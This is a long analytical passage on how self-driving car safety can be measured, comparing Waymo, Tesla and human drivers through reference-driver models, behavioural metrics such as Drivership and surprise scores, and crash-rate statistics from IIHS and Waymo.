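NIEON's response time depends on surprise, an approach that Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic settings*. A driver expects other road users to behave in a certain way and responds once there is enough evidence that they won't. Researchers mark when the first evidence appears and when the conflict becomes obvious. If the car ahead brakes hard, these two moments are close together and the model responds quickly. If a car drifts slowly out of its lane, the evidence takes longer to build up and the model takes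 longer to respond. The researchers based the timing on human responses in real traffic conflicts.

Waymo then tested NIEON and its own software in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, the simulated driver had to respond to somebody else's mistake. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIEON would have avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 75% and 93% for Waymo's software.

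Even a driver who never looked away would therefore have crashed in more than a third of these cases. This suggests that Waymo's software responds better than an attentive person, not just better than an average that includes drunk drivers. But the study covered few crashes, and Waymo supplied both the software and the model of the human driver, so the result is weaker evidence than the crash record.

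Koopman calls NIEON simplistic because it covers only how a driver responds once a conflict is visible. He would also check whether the car had already slowed because of its surroundings.

### The Santa Monica collision

This distinction mattered in January 2026, when a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

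If the model is right, the car responded far better than an attentive driver would have. A car's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. Waymo's injury rate doesn't reflect this difference, because a crash that causes a minor injury counts once at either speed.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Comparing the Waymo's braking with a human driver's from the same starting speed can't settle this, because a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

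A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed matters. With steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. In the distance over which the Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a car braking equally hard could have stopped completely from:

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

If the Waymo had been travelling about 1 mph slower, it might have stopped just short of the child. The model driver starts braking later, so it would have had to approach at about 12 mph to stop in time. These figures assume that both drivers brake equally hard and that the child is in the same place each time.

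Many careful drivers would probably pass double-parked cars outside a school at 12 mph or less when children are arriving. To find out how many, researchers would need to record how people drive there. The car may therefore have done better than Waymo's reference driver but worse than a careful one.

Hindsight makes it difficult to judge whether a car drove as well as a careful driver would have, though. Almost any collision could have been prevented by driving more slowly, but a car that always drove slowly enough to prevent one would be too slow to be practical.

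### Delay and the safety case

The main objection to judging cars case by case is that it could delay a technology that saves lives. People hear about the child in Santa Monica, but nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt if humans had driven Waymo's miles. The Department for Transport also argues against setting a standard higher than careful and competent because the extra requirements would slow down authorisation and postpone the safety benefits.

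A large fleet is also bound to have some crashes that look bad. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, so Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to almost 350 lifetimes of driving. Few people would expect 350 drivers to go their whole lives without one careless act. Koopman acknowledges that it's hard to know how to count licence points when thousands of cars have essentially the same driver.

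But shared software can also repeat the same mistake in every car. Koopman and Widen warn that a bad update or a power cut could cause many severe crashes at once, which past averages wouldn't predict. The harm from delay also depends on what regulators demand. The largest losses RAND estimated came from holding the cars back for twenty years, but correcting one dangerous behaviour should usually take much less time.

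Waymo itself uses a safety case to judge whether new software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation".

New software has no crash record of its own, so Waymo has to predict how it will perform. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) explains that the company does this by combining the record of earlier versions with simulations and supervised test drives. When a test driver takes over, engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise. Of the 47 collisions in data that Waymo released in 2020, 29 were simulated in this way. The company also tests its software in emergencies and studies minor collisions that could have been serious in slightly different circumstances.

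Favaro and three colleagues all worked at Waymo, but they share one of Koopman and Widen's main concerns, that relying too heavily on overall figures can hide unacceptable risk in individual events. Waymo, the company with the most to gain from crash counting, therefore sets criteria for both single events and overall performance.

Outsiders can't check a safety case as easily as they can recalculate a crash rate. Favaro and colleagues describe the types of criteria Waymo uses but not the thresholds, so readers can't tell how bad a single event would have to be to stop a release. The new UN rules would make a safety case part of the approval process, which would at least let regulators examine the evidence.

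## The case for judging driving as a whole

A self-driving car can match a careful driver in every emergency and still be a nuisance the rest of the time. It might sit at a four-way stop while everyone else takes a turn, or block somebody's driveway while waiting for a passenger when there is an empty space a few metres further on. Neither the crash rate nor a comparison with a reference driver like NIEON would measure this. Supporters of the third view think such behaviour still matters because the aim is good driving, and a low crash rate is one of its results.

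They then have to explain what good driving is and how to measure it. RAND's 2018 report, which Uber's self-driving division requested, was an early attempt. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader standard called Drivership. Laura Fraade-Blanar was the first author of both, and by 2025 she and three of her six co-authors worked at Waymo.

### Roadmanship and its four tests

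The RAND report introduced the word "roadmanship" for the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to the hazards that others create. If a driver pulls out of a side street and forces someone on the main road to brake hard, the driver who pulled out created the hazard. The RAND researchers wanted a measure that could distinguish between the two drivers, which a count of hard braking can't do. They also wanted it to be objective, to reward predictability, and to reflect both the written and unwritten rules of the road. Responding well to a hazard can mean breaking the law, for instance by crossing a solid line to avoid a crash.

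The closest thing they found was the safety envelope, a boundary around the car that engineers can define by distance, time or speed. The measure records how often something breaches the boundary, who was responsible and how quickly the car restores it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, one set of rules for drawing the boundary, requires a car to keep a safe distance ahead and to each side, respect right of way, and take care where something blocks its view. The rule about blocked views would have applied in Santa Monica, where a double-parked SUV hid the child.

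The researchers set four criteria for choosing between measures. A measure is valid if it tracks safety, reliable if people can apply it consistently and objectively, and feasible if they can get the data at a reasonable cost. It should also be hard to manipulate. The table gives their ratings for six examples.

| Measure | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile | High | High | Medium | High |
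| Serious injuries per mile | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Crashes with a set level of vehicle damage, per hour | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Safety-envelope violations | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Traffic violations | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Takeovers by test drivers | Low | Medium | High | Low |

These ratings are illustrations, and each depends on an exact method. The rating for safety-envelope violations, for example, compares different makes of self-driving car on the same fourteen blocks of downtown Seattle.

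Crash rates do well on validity because they directly measure the harm itself, such as deaths and serious injuries. They are also hard to manipulate, since the police, insurers and the people in the other car usually know about a serious crash. They do less well on feasibility. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues thought in 2018 that a fleet might need to drive hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate its safety. Waymo has since driven that far, but a company that starts next year will face the same problem.

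Safety-envelope violations happen much more often than crashes, so even a small fleet can produce a useful count. But the count depends on how each company defines the envelope, and in 2018 the industry had no agreed definition. A company that records a violation when the gap to the car ahead falls below one second will report fewer violations than a company that uses two seconds. The researchers marked the measure down because their denominator, the number of drivers or customers, could distort comparisons, but the lack of a common definition looks like the bigger problem.

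Their high mark for validity also seems generous. They reserved "high" for metrics that measure safety directly, and reasoned that almost every crash involves somebody breaking one of a limited number of driving rules. That may be true, but nearly all violations of those rules end harmlessly, so a fleet with more violations won't necessarily have more crashes.

The researchers concluded that no single measure was enough and suggested pairing measures with different weaknesses. One such pair would be a crash rate and a count of safety-envelope violations. Even this pair would cover only safety, so the car waiting across a driveway would pass.

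### What road users owe each other

Drivership is meant to cover that car as well. Fraade-Blanar and her co-authors introduce it with the death of Henry Bliss, the first person to die in a US car crash, who stepped off a New York streetcar in September 1899 and into the path of a car. The car was unusually close to the streetcar because of a parked truck. Perhaps the car's driver should have slowed down before entering such a narrow gap, the truck driver should have parked elsewhere, and Bliss should have looked. New York had no traffic code until 1903, so nobody had broken one, and a court acquitted the car's driver. A count of deaths would include Bliss's but wouldn't show whether any of the three should have acted differently.

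Earlier writers had mostly answered such questions by listing virtues. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues found that good drivers had been described as predictable, comfortable, courteous, assertive and fuel-efficient, among other things. Some of these qualities conflict, since merging assertively is often not courteous. An international standard says self-driving cars should show other road users respect and kindness. The researchers found this laudable but of little practical use.

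They start instead with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's question of what people owe each other. Scanlon thought that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. This approach suits roads because people often switch roles on them. Someone who drives to work becomes a pedestrian in the car park and may be a cyclist at the weekend, so a rule that favours drivers too much will eventually work against that person.

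### What drivers do and what they ought to do

Drivership means judging a car by what other people expect of it, and "expect" can mean two things. An empirical expectation is a belief about what drivers will do. If you are waiting to turn left as the light goes yellow, you may expect the oncoming car to speed up and go through, because you have often seen drivers do it. A normative expectation is a belief about what drivers ought to do. You may think the oncoming driver should stop if there is room, even if you doubt they will.

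Good driving, on this account, means meeting normative expectations, which are about what drivers ought to do. Otherwise, the fact that everyone speeds could excuse a car's speeding. The researchers also describe "furtherance" expectations, about what drivers could do to improve the roads. After a minor freeway collision, for example, people may expect the other driver to flee but think that both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. Both leaving at the next exit would be safer still, and people could in time come to think that drivers ought to do that.

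The expectation also has to be achievable. An average car needs about 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, and a recent record was 86 feet. People can reasonably expect a car to stop in 125 feet, but not in 75.

Speed limits are a harder case. The researchers say people should drive at a safe speed, with the posted limit as the guide. But in a footnote they restrict Drivership to expectations that most people follow, and on many roads most people exceed the limit, so it is hard to tell whether a robotaxi doing 65 mph in 75 mph traffic is driving well.

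### Safety and consideration

Some of these expectations are about safety, and others are about being considerate to people. Leaving a long gap to the car ahead in heavy rain is "safety-centric", because it directly affects the chance of an injury. Leaving a gap in a slow queue so that somebody can get out of a side street is "socially aware", because it spares that person a wait but hardly changes anyone's risk.

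Safety comes before courtesy. A driver who stops on a fast road to let somebody out is being kind but driving badly. The researchers say that a safe but discourteous driver can still meet the standard, and that driving can be improper even when it puts nobody at risk. Presumably some discourtesy is tolerable and some isn't, but they don't give weights or a threshold for telling which.

They do sort events by whether the driving was improper and whether it involved a risk of harm:

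- Waiting across a driveway is improper but carries little risk.
- Braking promptly for a child who runs into the road is proper driving in a risky situation.
- Tailgating is both improper and risky, so engineers should give it priority.

A car that drove properly may still be in a severe collision, and the researchers would not necessarily call the risk unreasonable. They also warn against judging one manoeuvre alone. A car that edges over a solid line to let an ambulance through may be driving well.

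### Turning expectations into numbers

The researchers would use a set of reference models, each covering part of the job, together with expert judgement, rather than one formula. For traffic law, they suggest testing whether a car can comply, then monitoring whether its violations on the road stay within a low permitted rate. Engineers could check, for instance, when it goes through a yellow light or where it stops relative to the line. The researchers would allow some violations because a car sometimes has to break a rule to avoid a crash or follow a police officer's instructions.

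NIEON would cover how a car responds to a conflict. To judge whether a car starts conflicts, they suggest measuring how much it surprises other people. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) does this with a machine-learning model trained on recorded traffic. The model forecasts where a vehicle could be over the next few seconds and how likely each position is. The vehicle's behavior counts as surprising if it ends up in a position the model rated unlikely.

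The usual formula for surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of what happened. It has the odd property that even the likeliest outcome scores above zero. If a driver had a 40% chance of going straight on and a 30% chance of turning each way, going straight on would score −ln(0.4), or 0.92, though it shouldn't surprise anyone. The researchers therefore compare what happened with the likeliest outcome:

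surprise = ln(probability of the likeliest outcome ÷ probability of what happened)

Going straight on now scores ln(1), which is zero.

They also developed a measure called Antithesis, which can pick up a surprising move earlier. It compares an old forecast with a new one about the same moment, and counts only outcomes that used to be unexpected and have become more likely. An outcome x was unexpected if the logarithm of its old probability was below the average for the whole forecast. For a forecast with a few separate outcomes, the measure is:

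Antithesis = sum of new P(x) × ln(new P(x) ÷ old P(x)), over those outcomes only

One of their real examples involves a driver who stopped abruptly during a right turn, so that the car behind had to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast from two seconds earlier gave a 99% chance that the driver would keep going and a 1% chance of a stop. Once the driver brakes, the chance of a stop rises to 80%. Stopping was unexpected and has become more likely, so it counts:

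0.80 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.01) = 3.5

Suppose a car on a freeway has its turn signal on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal, and the forecast gives each a 50% chance. If the car changes lanes, Antithesis is zero because neither outcome was unexpected. Bayesian surprise, an older measure, would be 0.69.

The score depends heavily on the cut-off for "unexpected", however. If the forecast had been 60% for staying in lane and 40% for changing, a lane change would score 0.92 rather than zero, though few people would find it much more surprising. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues acknowledge that other cut-offs are possible.

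A more basic problem is that the model learns from what drivers do, whereas Drivership depends on what they ought to do. At an intersection where nearly everyone rolls through the stop sign, a car that stops completely could get a high surprise score. A low score would show that the car drives like the local drivers, which is useful to know, but they may drive badly.

### Keeping a way out

A car can also leave itself no room for error before anyone does anything surprising. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, Johnson, Engström and Victor propose checking at every moment whether the driver has an "out", a way to escape without a collision. The idea goes back to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks described "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded" (quoted in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, 2026). Gibson and Crooks thought this field was an objective fact about the road,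 whether or not the driver was aware of it.

Johnson and his co-authors turn the idea into a calculation with reachability analysis, which computes everywhere a vehicle could go within its physical limits. They also account for the driver's abilities and what other road users might foreseeably do.

In a simplified case, a car follows 12 metres behind a van at 20 metres per second (45 mph). Both vehicles can brake equally hard, but the car's driver takes a second to respond, and the car covers 20 metres in that time. If the van braked as hard as it could, braking alone wouldn't prevent a collision. The next lane is empty, so the driver could still steer into it. Then a truck moves up alongside and stays level with the car, so the driver can no longer avoid a collision by changing lanes.

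Nothing has happened yet, and because all three vehicles are moving at the same speed, a time-to-collision calculation would show no danger. A good driver would drop back 8 metres to make braking safe again.

### What researchers have tested

Some parts of this scheme have much more evidence behind them than others. The NIEON model of a careful driver has been tested the most, including in Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes. Other such models have done less well. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a comparison between recordings of human drivers and two models from the UN lane-keeping rule. One model generally responded later than the human drivers did, and the other earlier.

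Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried their surprise measures on only two events, the right turn and a sudden cut-in, which they chose because someone had done something surprising in each. Antithesis peaked in both events and stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise did. These results are encouraging, but they give little indication of how many false alarms antithesis would raise over a million ordinary miles. In both events, a Waymo recorded a human driver making the surprising move, so neither tested a self-driving car's behaviour. The researchers also haven't yet worked out how to ignore surprises that don't matter, such as a pedestrian who suddenly crosses a path in a nearby park.

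The field of safe motion is a working calculation that its developers have demonstrated in different driving scenarios. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to study which evasive manoeuvres drivers choose, because earlier experiments had mostly measured how fast drivers respond. Their findings could help make the calculation's assumptions about drivers realistic, but a self-driving fleet's crash record would be a different kind of test.

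Drivership is still a framework, with no overall score or pass mark. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* calls it ongoing research and describes the 2025 paper as the first formal framing of the concept.

### Who chooses the measures

A standard this broad lets a developer choose measures that its cars will pass. The Drivership paper mentions several, including smooth movement, progress along the route compared with a daily average, and how rarely the car brakes or accelerates hard. A timid car would probably do well on smoothness and badly on progress, so its maker could publish the smoothness figures as evidence of good driving. Fraade-Blanar and her co-authors concede that what counts as good driving has "no objective answer". Crash counting leaves less room for this kind of selection, because a developer can't redefine an injury such as a broken leg.

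Supporters can reply that calculating a crash rate also involves choices, which a company could make in its own favour. The RAVE checklist limits this for crashes, and researchers could agree on a similar checklist for behaviour. A regulator could also judge the whole of driving and keep the crash rate by setting a separate minimum standard for each, much as Koopman proposes for the different aspects of safety.

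The other part of the reply is that outsiders should set the test. The RAND report suggests a common protocol for all developers, with vetted scenarios and fixed rules for passing. Its authors expected developers to build their cars to satisfy any such protocol and wanted it designed to limit gaming. University researchers have since developed two tests of this general kind, a Driver Licensing Test and a Driving Intelligence Test. The work, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), had federal funding and used the University of Michigan's test track.

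This seems a good answer to the objection, but only if outsiders make the choices. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want people outside the industry to help establish what society expects of self-driving cars. But they also suggest that developers might set internal benchmarks for obeying traffic law, and many of the tools for measuring driving come from Waymo. All three researchers who developed the surprise measure worked there, and they note that Waymo's patents may cover their ideas. A regulator that wanted every company to use the measure might first have to negotiate with Waymo, one of the companies it would be testing.

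## How firmly a crash rate can be known

A developer can't redefine a serious injury such as a broken leg, but most crashes are less severe. Before calculating a crash rate, researchers have to decide which minor crashes count, which human drivers make a fair comparison and how many miles are enough. Some of these choices barely affect the result, but others can make the same fleet look much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

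### Reading 736 crash reports

The main independent check on Waymo's record is a July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues for IIHS. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. General Motors, for instance, filed its own copy of every report from Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then cut these to 736 by dropping those that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris.

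For each of these, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. Two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted any crash that set off an airbag as reportable. They thought a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, so they considered only 22% even possibly reportable.

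Driverless Waymos had 64 of those 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate of 4.06 comes from about 900,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles. The 95% interval for the 68% reduction runs from 60% to 75%.

This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, as a recalculation from their published counts shows.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
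|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row isn't a fair comparison, because it compares all Waymo crashes, even scraped bumpers, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. But anyone who divides the number of crashes in the federal reports by Waymo's mileage will get a similar result.

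Lenient coding is unlikely to explain why Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match it, so the researchers would have had to dismiss 139 reportable crashes by mistake, or 45% of the 308 that they coded "no". Other fields in the reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of those "no" cases, compared with 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. Counting every "maybe" as reportable also raises Waymo's rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* deals with the same problem by trying both a strict and a loose definition of reportability for automated cars and for human drivers.

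The results by city are less uniform than the total suggests.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's figure is very weak evidence because it rests on two crashes. The overall result depends little on where Waymo drove. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

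Only two crashes on the list involved a Waymo running into the vehicle in front, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but chance could explain that difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it was based on just three crashes. Waymo's much larger record to June 2026 has 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

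Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that 31 of the 64 crashes in their study involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone in the Waymo. Empty cars therefore explain part of the fall in injuries, but not the fall in crashes overall.

Waymo also seems to have driven on slower roads. Nearly half its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. However, the police data lack a speed limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these cities, so the researchers couldn't adjust for the difference. Slower streets should make crashes milder, but they also tend to have more junctions and pedestrians, so the effect on the total number of crashes is hard to guess.

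The human crash rate is an average of good and bad drivers. Calculating a rate for good drivers alone would require their mileage, which no agency records. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a way to estimate it. The researcher Noah Goodall used recordings of everyday driving to estimate how much less often sober, rested and attentive people crash, then scaled down the overall rate accordingly. The resulting benchmark is stricter but depends on more assumptions.

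### Two answers for San Francisco

The 35% reduction in San Francisco covers all police-reportable crashes and probably understates the difference between self-driving cars and human drivers. In the Bay Area, 53% of human crashes in the police records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix and 43% in Los Angeles. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting may explain Phoenix's smaller share, but Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco. The most likely reason for the Bay Area's higher share is that fewer of its minor crashes get into police records, which makes the human crash rate there look lower than it is.

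Injury crashes are a more reliable basis for comparison, and both IIHS and Waymo publish figures for them. They agree that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they give different rates for both groups.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to 2024 | To June 2026 |
| Waymo miles | 16.0 million | 82.4 million |
| Waymo injury crashes | 5 | About 55 |
| Waymo rate per million miles | 0.31 | 0.67 |
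| Human rate per million miles | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Reduction | 76% | 90% |

The human crash rate in Waymo's comparison is 5.3 times the rate in IIHS's. One reason is that Waymo multiplies the recorded human rate by 1.47 to correct for underreporting. Without that correction, its human rate would be about 4.56. IIHS instead leaves out Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported, and does not raise the human rate.

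Another is Waymo's adjustment for where in the city its taxis drive. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that, after the commercial service began, this put the San Francisco benchmark more than 30% above the rate for the whole county. That leaves a factor of roughly:

5.3 ÷ (1.47 × 1.3) = 2.8

Most of this difference probably comes from the area each covers. IIHS used the whole urbanized region, including Oakland and other places around the bay, whereas Waymo uses the counties where it operates. The region's quieter suburbs bring down IIHS's average. The two also use different mileage data. In IIHS's data, human mileage in the San Francisco region supposedly rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, while crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in state reporting. They kept the figure because their checks showed it made little difference to the overall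 result, but the human injury rate for San Francisco fell from 1.39 to 1.09 in that one year.

Waymo's rate is about twice as high in its own comparison as in IIHS's, mainly because the two count injury crashes differently. Waymo includes any crash in which someone allegedly got hurt, even slightly. Among all the companies' reports, IIHS found 56 crashes in which the worst injury was minor and judged that 31 of them wouldn't have reached the police. Chance may also contribute, since the exact interval for the five crashes in IIHS's comparison is 1.6 to 11.7, or 0.10 to 0.73 per million miles, which includes the 0.67 in Waymo's.

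Both comparisons are defensible because each treats the two sides roughly consistently. IIHS's comparison suits readers who distrust corrections, while Waymo's better matches the streets where its cars drive. Even an unfair comparison, which sets Waymo's higher figure for its own cars (0.67) against IIHS's lower figure for human drivers (1.27), puts Waymo's rate 47% lower. So in San Francisco, Waymo's lower crash rate is much more certain than the size of the difference.

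For minor crashes, it can be unclear even whether self-driving cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Cruise once compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using an estimate of one human crash every 15,414 miles. That is about 65 per million miles, or 27 times the rate of 2.40 in IIHS's police data. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, argue that the estimate was too high, partly because the researchers who produced it chose a higher rate for the whole city than the one in which they had "high confidence". When those researchers left out impacts below 5 mph, they counted one crash every 85,027 miles, or about 12 per million.

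Waymo's minor crashes have also been hard to compare with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles and found clear reductions in injury crashes and police-reported crashes. Their result for crashes with any property damage was inconclusive because they couldn't find a matching human benchmark. Waymo's website gives two versions of the federal estimate of how many property-damage crashes go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. Adjusting for the first would multiply the recorded human rate by 2.5, and adjusting for the second would multiply it by 3.3.

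### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths leave less room for argument about what counts, but they are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its death rate can be known with much confidence. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND estimated that distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

If a fleet's true rate is r fatal events per mile and it drives m miles, the Poisson formula gives the probability of no fatal events as e^(−rm). For a clean record to be convincing, it should be unlikely for a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers. Setting that probability at 5% gives:

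e^(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = 3.0 and m = 3 ÷ r

Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles without a death. The 2024 rate of 1.20 gives 250 million.

Scanlon and colleagues object that the human rate should count vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths, to match how a robotaxi fleet's crashes are counted. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Using that rate cuts the required distance to about 136 million miles. The rate also matches Waymo's driving more closely than the national rate does, because it covers the same urban areas and excludes freeways.

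Waymo's 271.3 million miles are about twice that, but the 3 ÷ r formula applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated cars up to the end of 2024, but driverless Waymos were involved in at least two in 2025. In January, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in another car. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him. Neither Waymo seems to have caused the crash it was in, but a crash rate includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo probably hasn't had many more fatal crashes, because it reports only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death.

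Each fatal crash raises the distance a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. That distance is about 215 million miles with one fatal crash, 286 million with two and 352 million with three. Human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would be involved in two or fewer about 6% of the time, so two crashes are encouraging but fall just short of the usual 5% standard.

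At its recent pace, Waymo could drive another 15 million miles in about a month. If nobody died in a crash involving one of its cars in that time, Waymo would pass the test. But Scanlon and colleagues warn against waiting for a result to become statistically significant and then announcing it, since a company that checks often enough may eventually get a good result by luck. They recommend publishing the benchmark and fixing the study period before looking at the results.

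A small safety advantage is much harder to demonstrate than a large one. Over 4.5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 100 involvements in fatal crashes, and a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 80. Chance alone could move the 80 up or down by about 18, so even 4.5 billion miles would barely be enough to tell the two apart. Waymo would need more than 20 years to drive that far at its recent pace.

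Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but the counts are still small enough to mislead. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes a report on how robotaxis would affect New York, by a Hunter College research programme and the group Open Plans. The report puts Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes objects that a third of the case rests on a single incident, without which the ratio would fall to 1.0. If Waymo's rate is based on three crashes, the exact confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so Waymo's cars could be much safer or much more dangerous than those drivers.

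### Why old miles count for less

All these calculations assume that a fleet has a single underlying risk that stays constant. Human drivers come close to this because they change slowly as a group. But a single software update can change how every car in a robotaxi company's fleet drives. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) therefore treats each software release as a break in the risk an insurer covers.

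If an update makes the cars safer, the miles driven before it make them look worse than they are. More worryingly, those miles can also hide the effect of a bad update. If a fleet drove 250 million miles and then, after a bad update, crashed twice as often over the next 10 million, its overall crash rate would rise by only about 4%.

Counting only the current version's miles seldom gives enough data. In the first half of 2026, Waymo added about 92 million driverless miles in its four largest cities. Human drivers would have been involved in about two fatal crashes over that distance. Even if one version of the software had driven all those miles without a fatal crash, a fleet no safer than human drivers would do as well about 13% of the time. It's also unclear how large a change to the software must be to count as a new version.

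Scanlon and colleagues suggest calculating the rate over other periods, such as the most recent fixed number of miles, or the whole record with more weight on recent driving. These rates respond faster to a change and still include enough crashes to analyse, but they combine different versions of the driving system.

Insurers face the same difficulty when they set a price for one city. They usually take a weighted average of that city's record and the average for all cities, giving the city's record more weight the more it can be trusted. The insurance paper calculated the weight on each city's record for Waymo, using 648 crashes and 116 million miles in four cities. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so the average for all cities always counted for more.

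Injury crash rates can be known more firmly. At Waymo's current rate, a software version that drove 10 million miles should have about 7 injury crashes, compared with 38 for human drivers. That distance is enough to detect an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, but not one that made them slightly worse than the previous version.

### Tesla's nine crashes

Because Waymo's fleet is large, its record understates how serious these problems are for other companies. Critics of Tesla have pointed to nine reported crashes by its robotaxis in about 500,000 miles, or about 18 per million miles. That is more than four times IIHS's rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

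The comparison misleads because the human figure leaves out crashes that nobody reports to the police, which IIHS puts at roughly half of the total. Doubling the human rate to include them gives about 8 crashes per million miles. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as IIHS found for automated cars in general, Tesla would have two such crashes, or 4 per million miles, the same as the human rate before doubling.

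That would be too generous to Tesla, though. IIHS's 22% comes from reports filed under the old rules, when companies had to report almost any contact. Tesla's service began in June 2025, just as a higher damage threshold took effect, so a larger share of its reports probably describe crashes that a person would have reported.

A better comparison is with Waymo, because both companies file with the same regulator. Waymo had 7.45 reported crashes per million driverless miles on public roads in the IIHS data, and the old rules would have made its count higher. The exact interval for Tesla's nine crashes is 4.1 to 17.1, or about 8 to 34 per million miles, so even the low end is above Waymo's rate. Some of the nine might be incidents that IIHS would have excluded, such as bumps in parking lots. But an employee rode in Tesla's cars during that period and could step in, which may have prevented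 other crashes.

So the nine crashes suggest that Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than Waymo's. They offer no sign that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers, but they don't show that the cars were four times as dangerous either. Newer crash reports can't settle these comparisons without matching mileage data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, which appeared after the IIHS study, reports that companies other than Waymo still don't share that data.

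### Cummings and Waymo's researchers

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, has long doubted that self-driving cars will be safer than human drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* quotes her view that they may replace human driving errors with "human coding errors". An article on London Reconnections describes a public dispute on LinkedIn, where Waymo's head of safety promoted a new company study in which its cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Cummings replied with her own results, in which self-driving taxis crashed much more often. Neither study had been peer reviewed.

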